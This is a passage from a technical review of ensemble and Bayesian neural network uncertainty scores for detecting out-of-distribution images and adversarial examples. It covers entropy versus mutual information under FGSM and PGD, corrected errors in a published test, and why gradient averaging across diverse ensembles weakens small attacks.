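Recent benchmarks often separate near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD images, which do not. They also include scores that use more than the class probabilities, such as the energy score, which uses the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's features for an image lie from those of the nearest training class, and ViM combines features with logits.

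Two recent papers compare such scores with simpler ones. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) makes an ensemble from one trained network by perturbing its weights and then correcting for the effect on familiar inputs. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several scores from a single network and averages its results over six unfamiliar datasets. The AUROC figures below can be compared only within a row.

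| Test | One network | Ensemble | Energy or feature-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis, nine sets | 0.860 (entropy) | 0.882 (entropy) | 0.902 (energy, averaged over the ensemble) |
| *Perturb and Correct*, near-OOD | 0.735 (MSP) | 0.765 | 0.788 (Mahalanobis) |
| *Perturb and Correct*, far-OOD | 0.860 (MSP) | 0.879 | 0.926 (Mahalanobis) |
| *Multi-Method Ensemble*, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 (MSP) | not tested | 0.966 (ViM) |
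| *Multi-Method Ensemble*, CIFAR-100 | 0.756 (MSP) | not tested | 0.910 (ViM) |

In each row that includes an ensemble, the ensemble improves on the single network by two or three points, and a different kind of score improves on the ensemble. The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and combining several scores raised the AUROC on that dataset to 0.925. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.839 for entropy on a hard pair, using a lightweight ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. That figure comes from one run.

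Ensembles still perform well compared with other methods of estimating uncertainty. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that a deep ensemble separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN better than a single network, dropout or BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger benchmark on ImageNet, where a deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network on far-OOD images, which are very unlike the training data. The single network was much more competitive at deciding which familiar images to leave unclassified.

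### Familiar inputs with high entropy and strange inputs with low entropy

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores cannot fully solve the problem, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, while detection requires deciding whether the input belongs to any of them.

Entropy can be high for a familiar input, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and low for an unfamiliar one. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Training doesn't require the network to learn what else distinguishes an aeroplane from a pet. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and found that its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those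 for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. An entropy score would face the same problem, since the network computes its class probabilities from those features.

Adding more networks does not help if they all learn the same features. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their MNIST ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The linear classifier can show the same effect on an input unlike anything in the training data. Suppose three members have learned weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on a feature that separates two classes, and that each member's log-odds are its weight times the feature's value. When the feature has a value of 1, the members give the favoured class probabilities of 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77, and the predictive entropy is 0.58 nats. At a value of 10, far outside the training range, all three probabilities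 exceed 0.999 and the entropy is about 0.001 nats. The entropy falls because every member becomes more confident in the same class as the feature's value grows, even though the largest weight is 50% larger than the smallest.

### Drawn inputs and searched-for inputs

In all but one of these image tests, the researchers chose unfamiliar images without consulting the model's outputs. The AUROC therefore measures how well the detector performs on typical images from that collection, and a few unfamiliar images with low entropy hardly affect it. An attacker, however, uses the model's outputs, directly or through gradients, to find inputs that work, so the detector's rare failures matter most against adversarial examples.

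If 1% of unfamiliar images have entropy below the detector's threshold, a randomly drawn one has a 1% chance of evading detection. Someone who can check 500 independent images and submit the best one has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that evades it, even though the detector and its AUROC haven't changed. PGD searches much more efficiently than this, but only within the ε-ball around one image, which may not contain a low-entropy mistake. OOD results therefore don't show how entropy behaves under attack. Even an attacker who doesn't know about the detector may affect its score, because the classification loss and the entropy both depend on the same averaged probabilities.

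The exception is ImageNet-O, one of the nine sets that Xia and Bouganis used. It contains unfamiliar photographs chosen because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. The ensemble's predictive entropy detected them with an AUROC of 0.792, compared with an average of 0.893 on the other eight sets. Selection may not explain the whole drop, because the AUROC was 0.797 on a set of closely related ImageNet classes that were not selected this way. Selection may also have changed which score worked best. Mutual information was the weakest ensemble score on average but the best on ImageNet-O. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually more confident on these images and so had more room to disagree. Selecting the images was a mild form of search, because it altered no pixels and did not target the ensemble under test.

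## When do adversarial examples raise the entropy, and when do they lower it?

An attacker who ignores the detector and tries only to change the ensemble's answer can raise or lower the predictive entropy. Entropy tends to rise if the attack fools only some members, or if it stops soon after the answer changes. It tends to fall if the attack targets the averaged prediction and runs for many steps.

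### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Ratzlaff and Li expected entropy to rise, because a perturbation fitted to some networks should not affect others. Smith and Gal describe how an attack can lower entropy instead. The attack reduces the probability of the true class, and because the probabilities sum to one, the total probability of the other classes must rise. If that increase is concentrated on one wrong class, the entropy falls. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so a sufficiently confident mistake makes both scores low.

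If an attack removes all the probability from the true class, it must all go to the other class when there are only two. With ten classes, it could spread over the nine wrong ones and leave an entropy of up to 2.20 nats. The usual FGSM or PGD loss depends only on the true class, so it does not favour either concentrating the probability on one wrong class or spreading it over several. A targeted attack favours concentration because it maximises the probability of one chosen wrong class.

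A small example shows how a single attack can both raise and lower the entropy. Two networks each start with log-odds of 4 for the true class, a probability of 0.98. The attack works better on the first network, so each unit of progress lowers that network's log-odds by 2 and the other's by 1.

| Progress of the attack | True class, network 1 | True class, network 2 | True class, average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
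|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 8 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ensemble's prediction changes between 2 and 3. An attack that stops at 3 leaves the entropy more than seven times as high as on the clean image, so a detector should catch it easily. At 8, the entropy is lower than on the clean image, so the detector is likely to miss the attack.

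Adding members does not prevent this if the attack succeeds against the averaged prediction. The average probability of a class over M networks is at least 1/M times any one member's probability for it, so pₘ(y) ≤ M · p̄(y). If an attack on ten networks pushes the average probability of the true class down to 0.001, no member can give that class more than 0.01, so the members can disagree only about which wrong class to choose.

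### Why one step and many steps differ

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, write out the gradient that an attack on the averaged prediction follows. If Lₘ is the loss of member m alone, the gradient of the ensemble's loss is

Σₘ pₘ(y) ∇ₓLₘ / Σₘ pₘ(y)

Each member's gradient is weighted by the probability that the member still gives the true class. A member that the attack has already fooled therefore has almost no influence, and the next step mainly targets members it hasn't fooled. A member that is nearly certain of the true class also contributes little, because its own loss gradient is close to zero, so the attack doesn't always fool every member.

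PGD recomputes these weights at every step and uses any steps left after the prediction changes to raise the loss further. FGSM computes the weights once, at the clean image, where most members are usually right. At the same ε, FGSM therefore often ends near a class boundary, where only some members misclassify the image, while PGD ends well beyond it.

The effect on entropy depends more on where the attack stops than on how many steps it takes. A many-step attack that stops as soon as the predicted class changes also raises entropy, which may have happened in the HyperGAN experiment.

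### Early evidence from FGSM

Rawat and colleagues trained four kinds of BNN on MNIST, including one that used dropout, and ran FGSM against the average of 100 sampled networks. They measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, the share of sampled networks that do not predict the most common class. All three scores rose well above their values on clean images as ε increased. They also rose when the FGSM examples came from a separately trained ordinary network.

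Random Gaussian noise raised the scores in much the same way, although accuracy fell more slowly. Rawat and colleagues conclude that BNNs may treat an adversarial image as lying away from the training data. But distance from the training data can't alone explain the uncertainty of one of their four networks. It was highly uncertain about digits with imperceptible changes, yet confident about meaningless noise whose pixels had the same statistics as MNIST.

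Their closest comparison between attacked and noisy images uses ε = 0.5, well above the usual MNIST radius, so it has little bearing on small perturbations. They also did not run an iterative attack or report how many attacks a detector would catch at a given false-alarm rate. Their results show that FGSM raises entropy on average for small networks on an easy dataset.

### The case for mutual information

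Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, the small region of image space that realistic images occupy. If so, both scores should rise on adversarial images, while only predictive entropy should rise on images that are ambiguous but realistic.

They tested this by moving from one MNIST digit to another of a different class in two ways. The first blended the pixels, which produces two overlaid digits unlike anything in the training set. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, and moved gradually between the compressed versions. This produces plausible but ambiguous digits. Predictive entropy was high midway along both routes, but mutual information peaked on the pixel blend and stayed roughly constant on the autoencoder route. The midpoints of 3,000 random pairs followed the same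 pattern.

The experiment supports the distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar images, but it involved no attack. An attacker can aim for images on which the networks agree. When Smith and Gal mapped a dropout network's uncertainty across a two-dimensional compressed space, they found "holes" where the network was confident about nonsense images, one of which it classified as a 2. A small ensemble of dropout networks with different starting weights removed some of the holes, but an attack could still exploit the rest.

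Their test with real attacks used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new classification layer, and averaged its predictions over 20 passes with dropout on. The attacks were FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which is a version of PGD, and the Momentum Iterative Method (MIM), which also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise. These are the AUROC values they published, with ε on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, where 5 is about 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1.

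| Attack | ε | Share of attacks that changed the label | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| MIM | 5 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| FGSM | 5 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BIM | 10 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| MIM | 10 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| FGSM | 10 | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Under BIM, attacked images nearly always had lower entropy than unattacked ones, as one would expect if the attack had gone well past the boundary. Smith and Gal also suggest that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network, which would raise their entropy. A detector that flagged low entropy instead of high would have scored 0.93, better than mutual information, which had appeared to be the only useful score.

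FGSM does not fit the expected pattern, since neither score detected its adversarial examples clearly better than chance. Nearly half the FGSM attacks failed, but excluding them lowered the AUROC of mutual information to about 0.49 at both radii.

### What went wrong in the cats-and-dogs test

Feng and colleagues examined the code for this test and found three errors. One involved batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features by their average and spread. The network should calculate these values from the current batch of images during training, then use fixed, stored values at test time. The code instead left the layers in training mode during the test and processed the clean, noisy and attacked images separately. An image's score could therefore depend on which group it was in, which is what the detector was supposed to identify.

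The code also mistakenly clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although the images used a scale of 0 to 255. Most of the picture disappeared, the noisy images became very similar to one another, and their mutual information became very small. The noisy images counted as negatives in the test, so attacked images could easily score higher than the average negative.

A rough calculation shows how much the noisy images could raise the AUROC. Suppose that half the negatives were noisy and that all of them had lower mutual information than every attacked image. The AUROC would be 1 against the noisy half, so an overall AUROC of 0.73 would mean 0.46 against clean images, slightly worse than chance. After correcting the batch normalisation, Feng and colleagues found that the noisy images distorted the results even more.

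The last error weakened the attacks. A softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The model already output probabilities, but the attack software applied a softmax again. This turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27, so the attack worked with a flattened version of the prediction.

After making the corrections, Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. If uncertainty identified the attacked images, accuracy should have risen as they rejected more. Instead it stayed roughly flat or fell, even when a ten-step PGD attack targeted only accuracy, and the detector did worse against a forty-step attack. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. They did not recalculate the AUROC, but the published value of 0.73 is no longer evidence that mutual information detects attacks. The interpolation result comes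 from a separate experiment, which they did not dispute.

### FGSM and PGD against the averaged prediction

Feng and colleagues also ran their own tests, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They attacked the averaged prediction with FGSM and forty-step PGD, at the usual radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector rejected images in order of predictive entropy, and they averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

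The table below compares this average with what random rejection would give. Rejecting images at random doesn't change the expected accuracy, so this baseline is the mean of the published accuracies on clean and attacked images. Of the two kinds of variational inference, one fits a distribution over the networks' weights and the other fits a distribution over the functions the networks compute.

| Dataset and method | FGSM: random rejection | FGSM: rejection by entropy | PGD: random rejection | PGD: rejection by entropy |
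|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60% | 87% | 50% | 63% |
| MNIST, dropout | 55% | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| MNIST, variational (weights) | 51% | 75% | 50% | 35% |
| MNIST, variational (functions) | 71% | 89% | 50% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 60% | 77% | 49% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, variational (weights) | 66% | 82% | 50% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, variational (functions) | 69% | 85% | 49% | 21% |

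Entropy helped against FGSM in every row. Against PGD, it did worse than random rejection in every row except one, because the detector rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. PGD lowered the entropy by pushing the prediction far enough towards a wrong answer, even though the attack did not target entropy and the networks had ten classes.

The loss on the images that the detector accepted shows how far PGD moved predictions away from the true class. For the MNIST dropout network, the average loss was 1.70 nats under FGSM and 10.42 nats under PGD, which correspond to typical true-class probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.00003. These averages also depend on which images the detector rejected, so they don't measure the attack alone, but the gap is very large.

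Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the exception in the table. It approximates the Bayesian distribution more closely, which may preserve some useful disagreement. The advantage did not carry over to FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where accuracy under PGD was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random rejection. Feng and colleagues could test the method only on a small network.

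### When the attack targets one member

Schweighofer and colleagues tested the case where the attacker knows only one network in the ensemble. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four image datasets, then ran FGSM and PGD at ε = 8/255 against a single network. They used only images that this network had classified correctly and kept only the attacks that fooled it, so the AUROC measures how well each score separates successful attacks from the original images.

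FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network's prediction, and raised that of the averaged prediction more. Predictive entropy and the members' average entropy were the most effective scores, while measures of disagreement, including mutual information, did worse. This surprised the researchers, but it is consistent with an attack that leaves images near class boundaries. If many members are each unsure, the entropy rises without much disagreement between them.

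Under PGD, the attacked network became more confident than it had been on the original images, while the entropy of the averaged prediction rose slightly. The ranking reversed, and measures of disagreement were now the best scores, probably because the attacked network had confidently chosen a wrong class that some of the other nine networks had not chosen.

Schweighofer and colleagues then reversed the detection rule for PGD, treating low uncertainty as the sign of an attack. The entropy of the attacked network alone worked best under this rule. They stress that this gives no real protection, because the defender must know which network the attacker used and that the attack made that network very confident. An attacker could avoid detection by keeping the network's entropy close to its original value.

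They expected an attack on the averaged prediction to give similar results, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The tests by Feng and colleagues suggest otherwise for PGD. When PGD attacked the average of the sampled networks, entropy was usually lower than on clean images, and the slight rise disappeared. But the two experiments used different models. Independently trained networks may be harder to fool together than networks sampled from one BNN, so PGD might leave more disagreement in a deep ensemble. If PGD drives the average probability of the true class close to zero, though, the bound on each member's probability applies to any ensemble.

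### Disagreement among unlike classifiers

Mixing different kinds of models should make it harder for one perturbation to fool them all. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) applies this idea to network intrusion detection, which sorts computer traffic into harmless activity and different types of attack. The ensemble's six classifiers include tree-based, linear and neural models. Olukola and Rahimi measure disagreement by the variance of the classifiers' probabilities, which Smith and Gal showed is closely related to mutual information.

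Disagreement, entropy and a measure of distance from ordinary traffic each performed poorly as a detector on its own, with AUROC values between 0.138 and 0.549. Olukola and Rahimi therefore combine the three in a weighted sum, and the best weights depend on the attack. Disagreement has the largest average weight for gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD, while distance from ordinary traffic matters most for "morphing", which changes the statistical properties of the traffic.

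The full system predicts the type of attack before setting the weights, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.942. That is 36.3 points higher than with one set of weights for every attack, which implies an AUROC of 0.579 with fixed weights. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.971 for a learned combination of the three signals, which is hard to reconcile with 0.579.

This test favors the defender, which learns the weights from examples of the same kinds of attack. The high AUROC therefore depends partly on knowing the kinds of attack in advance. The researchers also tried two attacks designed with full knowledge of the system, which succeeded 4.2% of the time, but they caution that testing two variants is not a guarantee.

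### Which score suits which attack

Predictive entropy detects FGSM attacks better than mutual information does, whether the attack targets one network or the ensemble average. It includes both the disagreement between members and each member's own uncertainty near a class boundary, whereas mutual information omits that uncertainty, which is often the larger part. Mutual information is more useful when a many-step attack has made one network confidently wrong without fooling the others, as in the PGD test by Schweighofer and colleagues.

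Neither predictive entropy nor mutual information reliably detects a successful many-step attack on the whole ensemble. Mutual information had no advantage in the corrected cats-and-dogs test, and predictive entropy was often lower for adversarial images than for clean ones in the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Flagging unusually low entropy would catch some of these adversarial images, but it would also flag easy clean images that a good classifier is right to be confident about.

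A detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low entropy, but most clean images would have to fall between the two thresholds. In the two-network example, the entropy passes through that range during the attack. At a progress of about 7.3, the ensemble gives the wrong class a probability of 0.98, and its entropy is 0.09 nats, the same as on the clean image. An attack that stops there evades the detector even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

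## Why is a small gradient attack harder to find against a large, diverse ensemble?

The members of an ensemble usually predict the same, correct class for a clean image, but the pixel changes that would most harm the prediction differ from member to member. Averaging preserves their shared confidence, while their gradients partly cancel, so a small step along the averaged gradient has less effect than a step of the same size would have against a single network. This effect depends on diversity in the members' input gradients, which diversity in their weights does not guarantee.

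### The perturbation an attacker needs

Suppose the ensemble averages its members' logits. Let the margin g(x) be the averaged logit of the true class minus that of a particular wrong class. The ensemble prefers the true class while the margin is positive. Close to x,

g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + η · ∇g(x)

As in the linear model behind FGSM, the attacker lowers the margin fastest by moving every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its gradient. The margin then falls by ε‖∇g(x)‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It reaches zero at

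ε ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁

When there are several wrong classes, the one with the smallest ratio of margin to gradient L1 norm determines the ε needed. For example, if that class has a margin of 8 and a gradient L1 norm of 2,000, the attack needs ε = 0.004.

If every member has a margin of 8 and a gradient with an L1 norm of 2,000, the averaged margin is also 8, but the averaged gradient has a norm of 2,000 only if no two members' gradients have opposite signs on any pixel. Any conflict in sign lowers the norm and raises the ε needed. In their adversarial test, Ratzlaff and Li add the logits instead of averaging them, which multiplies both the margin and its gradient by M and leaves their ratio unchanged.

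### How much the gradients cancel

The cosine between two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose M margin gradients all have the same length (the L2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length) and every pair has cosine ρ. Expanding the squared length of their average gives M terms that pair a gradient with itself and M(M − 1) terms that pair different gradients. Relative to a single gradient, the average has length

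√(1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ)

| Cosine ρ | 5 networks | 10 networks | 100 networks | 1,000 networks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Adding networks shrinks the 1/M term but not ρ, so the length of the averaged gradient never falls below √ρ. At ρ = 0.1, increasing the ensemble from 10 networks to 100 shortens the averaged gradient by a quarter, and increasing it from 100 to 1,000 shortens it by another 4%. At ρ = 0.5, the averaged gradient is only slightly shorter with 100 networks than with five.

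If the L1 norm shrinks by the same factor, the ε needed grows by the inverse of that factor. At ρ = 0.1, the image that needed ε = 0.004 against one network would need about 0.009 against 10 networks, 0.012 against 100 and 0.013 against 1,000. FGSM at ε = 0.01 would therefore succeed against the ensemble of 10 and fail against the larger two. These numbers are only an illustration, but they match Ratzlaff and Li's remark that such small adversarial examples are hard to find for large ensembles. The two larger ensembles would still have adversarial examples at slightly larger ε.

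Gradients that oppose each other would cancel even more, but the gradients in a large ensemble can't oppose each other much on average. The squared length of their average can't be negative, so the average cosine between pairs of gradients can't be lower than −1/(M − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 networks.

### The direction that survives

Averaging many gradients leaves mostly the direction that the members share, and a step in that direction also works against networks outside the ensemble. Suppose a new network comes from the same source, and its gradient has the same length as the members' gradients and the same cosine ρ with each of them as they have with each other. A short step along the averaged gradient lowers the new network's margin more slowly than a member's, but the gap shrinks as the ensemble grows. At ρ = 0.1, the new network's margin falls at 36% of a member's rate with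 5 members, 53% with 10, 92% with 100 and 99% with 1,000.

A large ensemble is therefore harder to fool with a small step, but a perturbation that does fool it should transfer almost fully to new networks.

### Why a low cosine may not help

The cosine describes L2 lengths, but the effect of an attack with an L∞ limit depends on the gradient's L1 norm. The two norms shrink by the same factor if averaging doesn't change how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. This holds, for example, if the gradient's entries resemble draws from a zero-mean Gaussian both before and after averaging, because the L1 norm is then about 0.8√d times the L2 norm, where d is the number of pixel values.

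Averaging two networks' gradients does not weaken the attack if the networks rely on entirely separate sets of pixels. Their gradients are perpendicular, so if they are equally long, the average has 71% of the L2 length of either one. But if both gradients have the same L1 norm, their average has that L1 norm too, and the attacker can change both sets of pixels at once without increasing ε. The same is true of any number of networks that rely on separate pixels, even though the cosine between every pair of gradients is zero. To first order, averaging weakens FGSM and PGD only where the members' gradients have opposite signs on the same pixels.

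In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) note that ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, leave many zeros in the loss gradient. Some of the low cosines between the gradients of ReLU networks could therefore occur because the gradients are nonzero on different pixels.

### Measured gradient cosines

Several researchers have measured cosines between the gradients of separately trained networks, but not for HyperGAN. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports values close to zero for every pair of image classifiers it compares. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives averages for the surrogate models an attacker uses to make adversarial examples and for the models the attacker then tries them on. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 models built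 on the wiring of a fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks (CNNs).

The last column below is √ρ, the shortest relative length that averaging could reach if the cosine stayed the same in an unlimited ensemble.

| Source | Networks compared | Mean cosine | √ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* | surrogates with each other | 0.185 | 0.43 |
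| *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* | test models with each other | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* | surrogates with test models | 0.024 | 0.15 |
| *FlyHack* | fly-based models with each other | 0.137 | 0.37 |
| *FlyHack* | CNNs of the same size | −0.076 | none |

Even a small cosine matters because the limit depends on its square root. A cosine of 0.024 would prevent averaging from shortening the gradient by more than a factor of about 6.5. Such a value is also unlikely to be chance, since two random directions in the space of 224 by 224 pixel colour images typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude.

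The CNNs in *FlyHack* are the closest match to an ordinary deep ensemble, because the compared networks are the same size and have different random seeds. But there were only two networks of each size, so the negative average comes from just three pairs. Also, an ensemble of more than 14 networks with gradients of equal length can't have an average as low as −0.076.

Ratzlaff and Li measured variation in weights, not in gradients. They found that an attack on one generated network fooled 50% to 70% of the others, which suggests that the networks share some adversarial directions. We can't infer the cosine between their gradients from this, because a large enough perturbation can transfer even when the shared part of the gradient is small.

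The evidence on how well cosines predict transfer is mixed. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found them an almost perfect predictor among variants of one defence for LeNet, a small image classifier. In *FlyHack*, the fly-based models had more similar gradients than the CNNs, but which group's attacks transferred more often depended on the perturbation size. When the researchers scaled perturbations to each source network's threshold, 15% transferred between fly-based models and 29% between CNNs of the same size. At a fixed perturbation size, 61% transferred between fly-based models and 50% between CNNs. The researchers treat these rates as descriptive, partly because they had so few CNNs.

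### What the first-order estimate omits

A single attack can work against two networks even if their gradients are perpendicular. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) points out that a small step along one network's gradient leaves the other unaffected to first order, but a step along the average of the two gradients affects both. If the gradients are equally long, the step along the average reduces each network's margin 71% as fast as a step of the same L2 length along that network's own gradient.

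The estimate also assumes that the margin shrinks at a constant rate from x to the boundary. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* shows why this can be misleading. It maps the predictions of several classifiers across a plane that contains one network's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. The networks' gradients at the starting image are nearly perpendicular to each other, but their decision boundaries in the plane align closely. Moving along one network's gradient can therefore take an image across other networks' boundaries, even if this would be hard to predict from their gradients at the starting image.

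PGD can exploit this curvature because it recomputes the gradient after each step. It may reach a region where the members' gradients align better than at x, and the ensemble then fails at a smaller ε than estimated. Curvature can also hinder the attack by making a steep slope level off.

Real members also have unequal margins and gradients. One network with very large logits can dominate the average, so an ensemble of 100 behaves more like an ensemble of a few. If the attacker has to fool every member, not just change the averaged prediction, the most resistant member determines the ε needed. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead of logits, the members' gradients have different weights, which change during the attack.

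### Carbone's theorem

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue that in an idealised BNN the gradients cancel completely. Their theorem concerns the data manifold, the set of inputs that the source of the data can produce. They assume that:

- the manifold is smooth almost everywhere;
- the training data are unlimited, and the networks are large enough and trained for long enough to have zero loss everywhere on the manifold;
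- the ensemble is the exact Bayesian distribution over weights, with a prior that does not favour any of the networks that fit the data equally well.

Under these assumptions, the expected gradient of the loss is zero at almost every point on the manifold:

⟨∇ₓL(x, w)⟩ = 0

Here w is the network's weights, and the angle brackets denote the average over the Bayesian distribution.

If the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, moving along the manifold does not change it, so any gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. If realistic images filled the whole space around x, there would be no perpendicular direction and so no gradient to follow. Carbone and colleagues therefore conclude that gradient attacks can succeed in this limit only because the manifold has fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.

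The other half of the argument is that normal gradients cancel across the ensemble. Suppose a network has normal gradient v at x. Adding a function that is zero on the manifold and has gradient −2v at x gives another network that makes the same predictions on the manifold but has normal gradient −v. Both networks fit the data equally well and have equal prior probability, so they have equal weight in the ensemble.

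A simple example is the linear classifier trained on images whose corner pixel is always blank. Every image on the data manifold has a blank corner, so changing that pixel moves an image in a direction normal to the manifold. Weights of +5 and −5 on the pixel fit the data equally well. If the prior is symmetric about zero, the average weight is zero, so the ensemble's averaged logits do not depend on the pixel even though individual members' logits do.

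Changing that pixel can still affect the entropy. Suppose two members each have a margin of 4 for the true class, and ink in the corner raises one margin by 8 and lowers the other by 8. Their probabilities for the true class are then nearly 1 and about 0.02. The average is 0.51, so the prediction is still correct, but its entropy is close to the two-class maximum of 0.693 nats. In this favourable case, the attack triggers the entropy detector without changing the predicted class.

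For networks drawn independently, the average dot product of two gradients equals the squared length of the expected gradient. An expected gradient of zero therefore corresponds to ρ = 0 in the table of relative lengths. In that case, averaging 100 sampled networks still leaves a gradient about a tenth as long as a single network's, because a finite ensemble only approximates the expectation.

### Gaps in the proof and a later version

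Taken literally, the theorem has a weakness. A differentiable loss that is never negative must have a zero gradient wherever its value is zero, so every perfectly fitted network would have a zero loss gradient on the manifold without any averaging. Cancellation matters for the gradients of the networks' outputs, which can be large even where the loss is zero.

The symmetry argument is also incomplete, because it shows that each network has an opposite partner but not that the networks on the two sides have equal total weight. In a later paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Bortolussi, Carbone and the same four colleagues describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and prove a version of it for the outputs of infinitely wide BNNs.

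With Gaussian priors, such a BNN is equivalent to a Gaussian process. Its average prediction at x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training points, and these similarities depend on dot products. If all the data lie in a flat subspace, a small move perpendicular to it doesn't change the dot product of x with any training point, and changes the length of x only to second order. The average prediction therefore has no slope in that direction, however many training points there are.

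Real images don't lie in a flat subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately if the manifold is nearly flat around x, but they do not prove this. They also stress that only the average gradient vanishes, and that individual networks can still have large gradients normal to the manifold.

They tested the result on a problem with two inputs, where all the data lie on a line. The table gives the average size of the output's gradient at 70 points on the line, for BNNs sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and for single networks with ordinary training.

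| Hidden neurons | BNN, normal to the line | BNN, along the line | Single network, normal | Single network, along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 1.20 | 0.434 | 1.55 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 1.20 | 0.261 | 1.54 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 1.20 | 0.123 | 1.53 |

At 512 neurons, the BNN's gradient perpendicular to the line is about a ninth of the single network's. The gradient along the line hardly changes, because the function being learned varies in that direction. Similarly, averaging would not protect an image classifier against a small change that moves an image along the manifold towards another class.

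On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Carbone and colleagues found that the averaged loss gradient came close to zero with about 100 sampled networks. This shrinkage doesn't show that the limit is zero, because the average of 100 gradients is 10% as long as a single gradient if ρ = 0 and still only 14% as long if ρ = 0.01.

The theorem doesn't cover HyperGAN. Its training has no Bayesian prior that would give equal weight to opposite gradients perpendicular to the manifold, and its discriminator receives only the mixer's output. Carbone and colleagues suspect that other kinds of ensemble can have the same property, but they expect resampling the training data not to work, because it varies the networks along the manifold instead of perpendicular to it.

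### Why a zero gradient does not rule out a nearby adversarial example

A gradient describes the slope at one point. Suppose the averaged margin is 8 at x and falls to 8 − 500,000t² when the attacker changes every pixel by t in a certain pattern of signs. The slope at x is zero, but the margin reaches zero at t = 0.004, so there are adversarial examples just beyond that radius. FGSM cannot find them because it relies on the gradient at x. PGD also gets stuck if it starts at x, but from a random starting point it will usually have a slope to follow.

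This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns points on the manifold. A random start normally takes the attacker off the manifold, where the expected gradient need not be zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that attacks starting elsewhere in the ε-ball will fail in the limit, although Carbone and colleagues infer that all gradient attacks will. The later paper makes more cautious claims about attacks that don't use gradients, which the guarantee does not cover.

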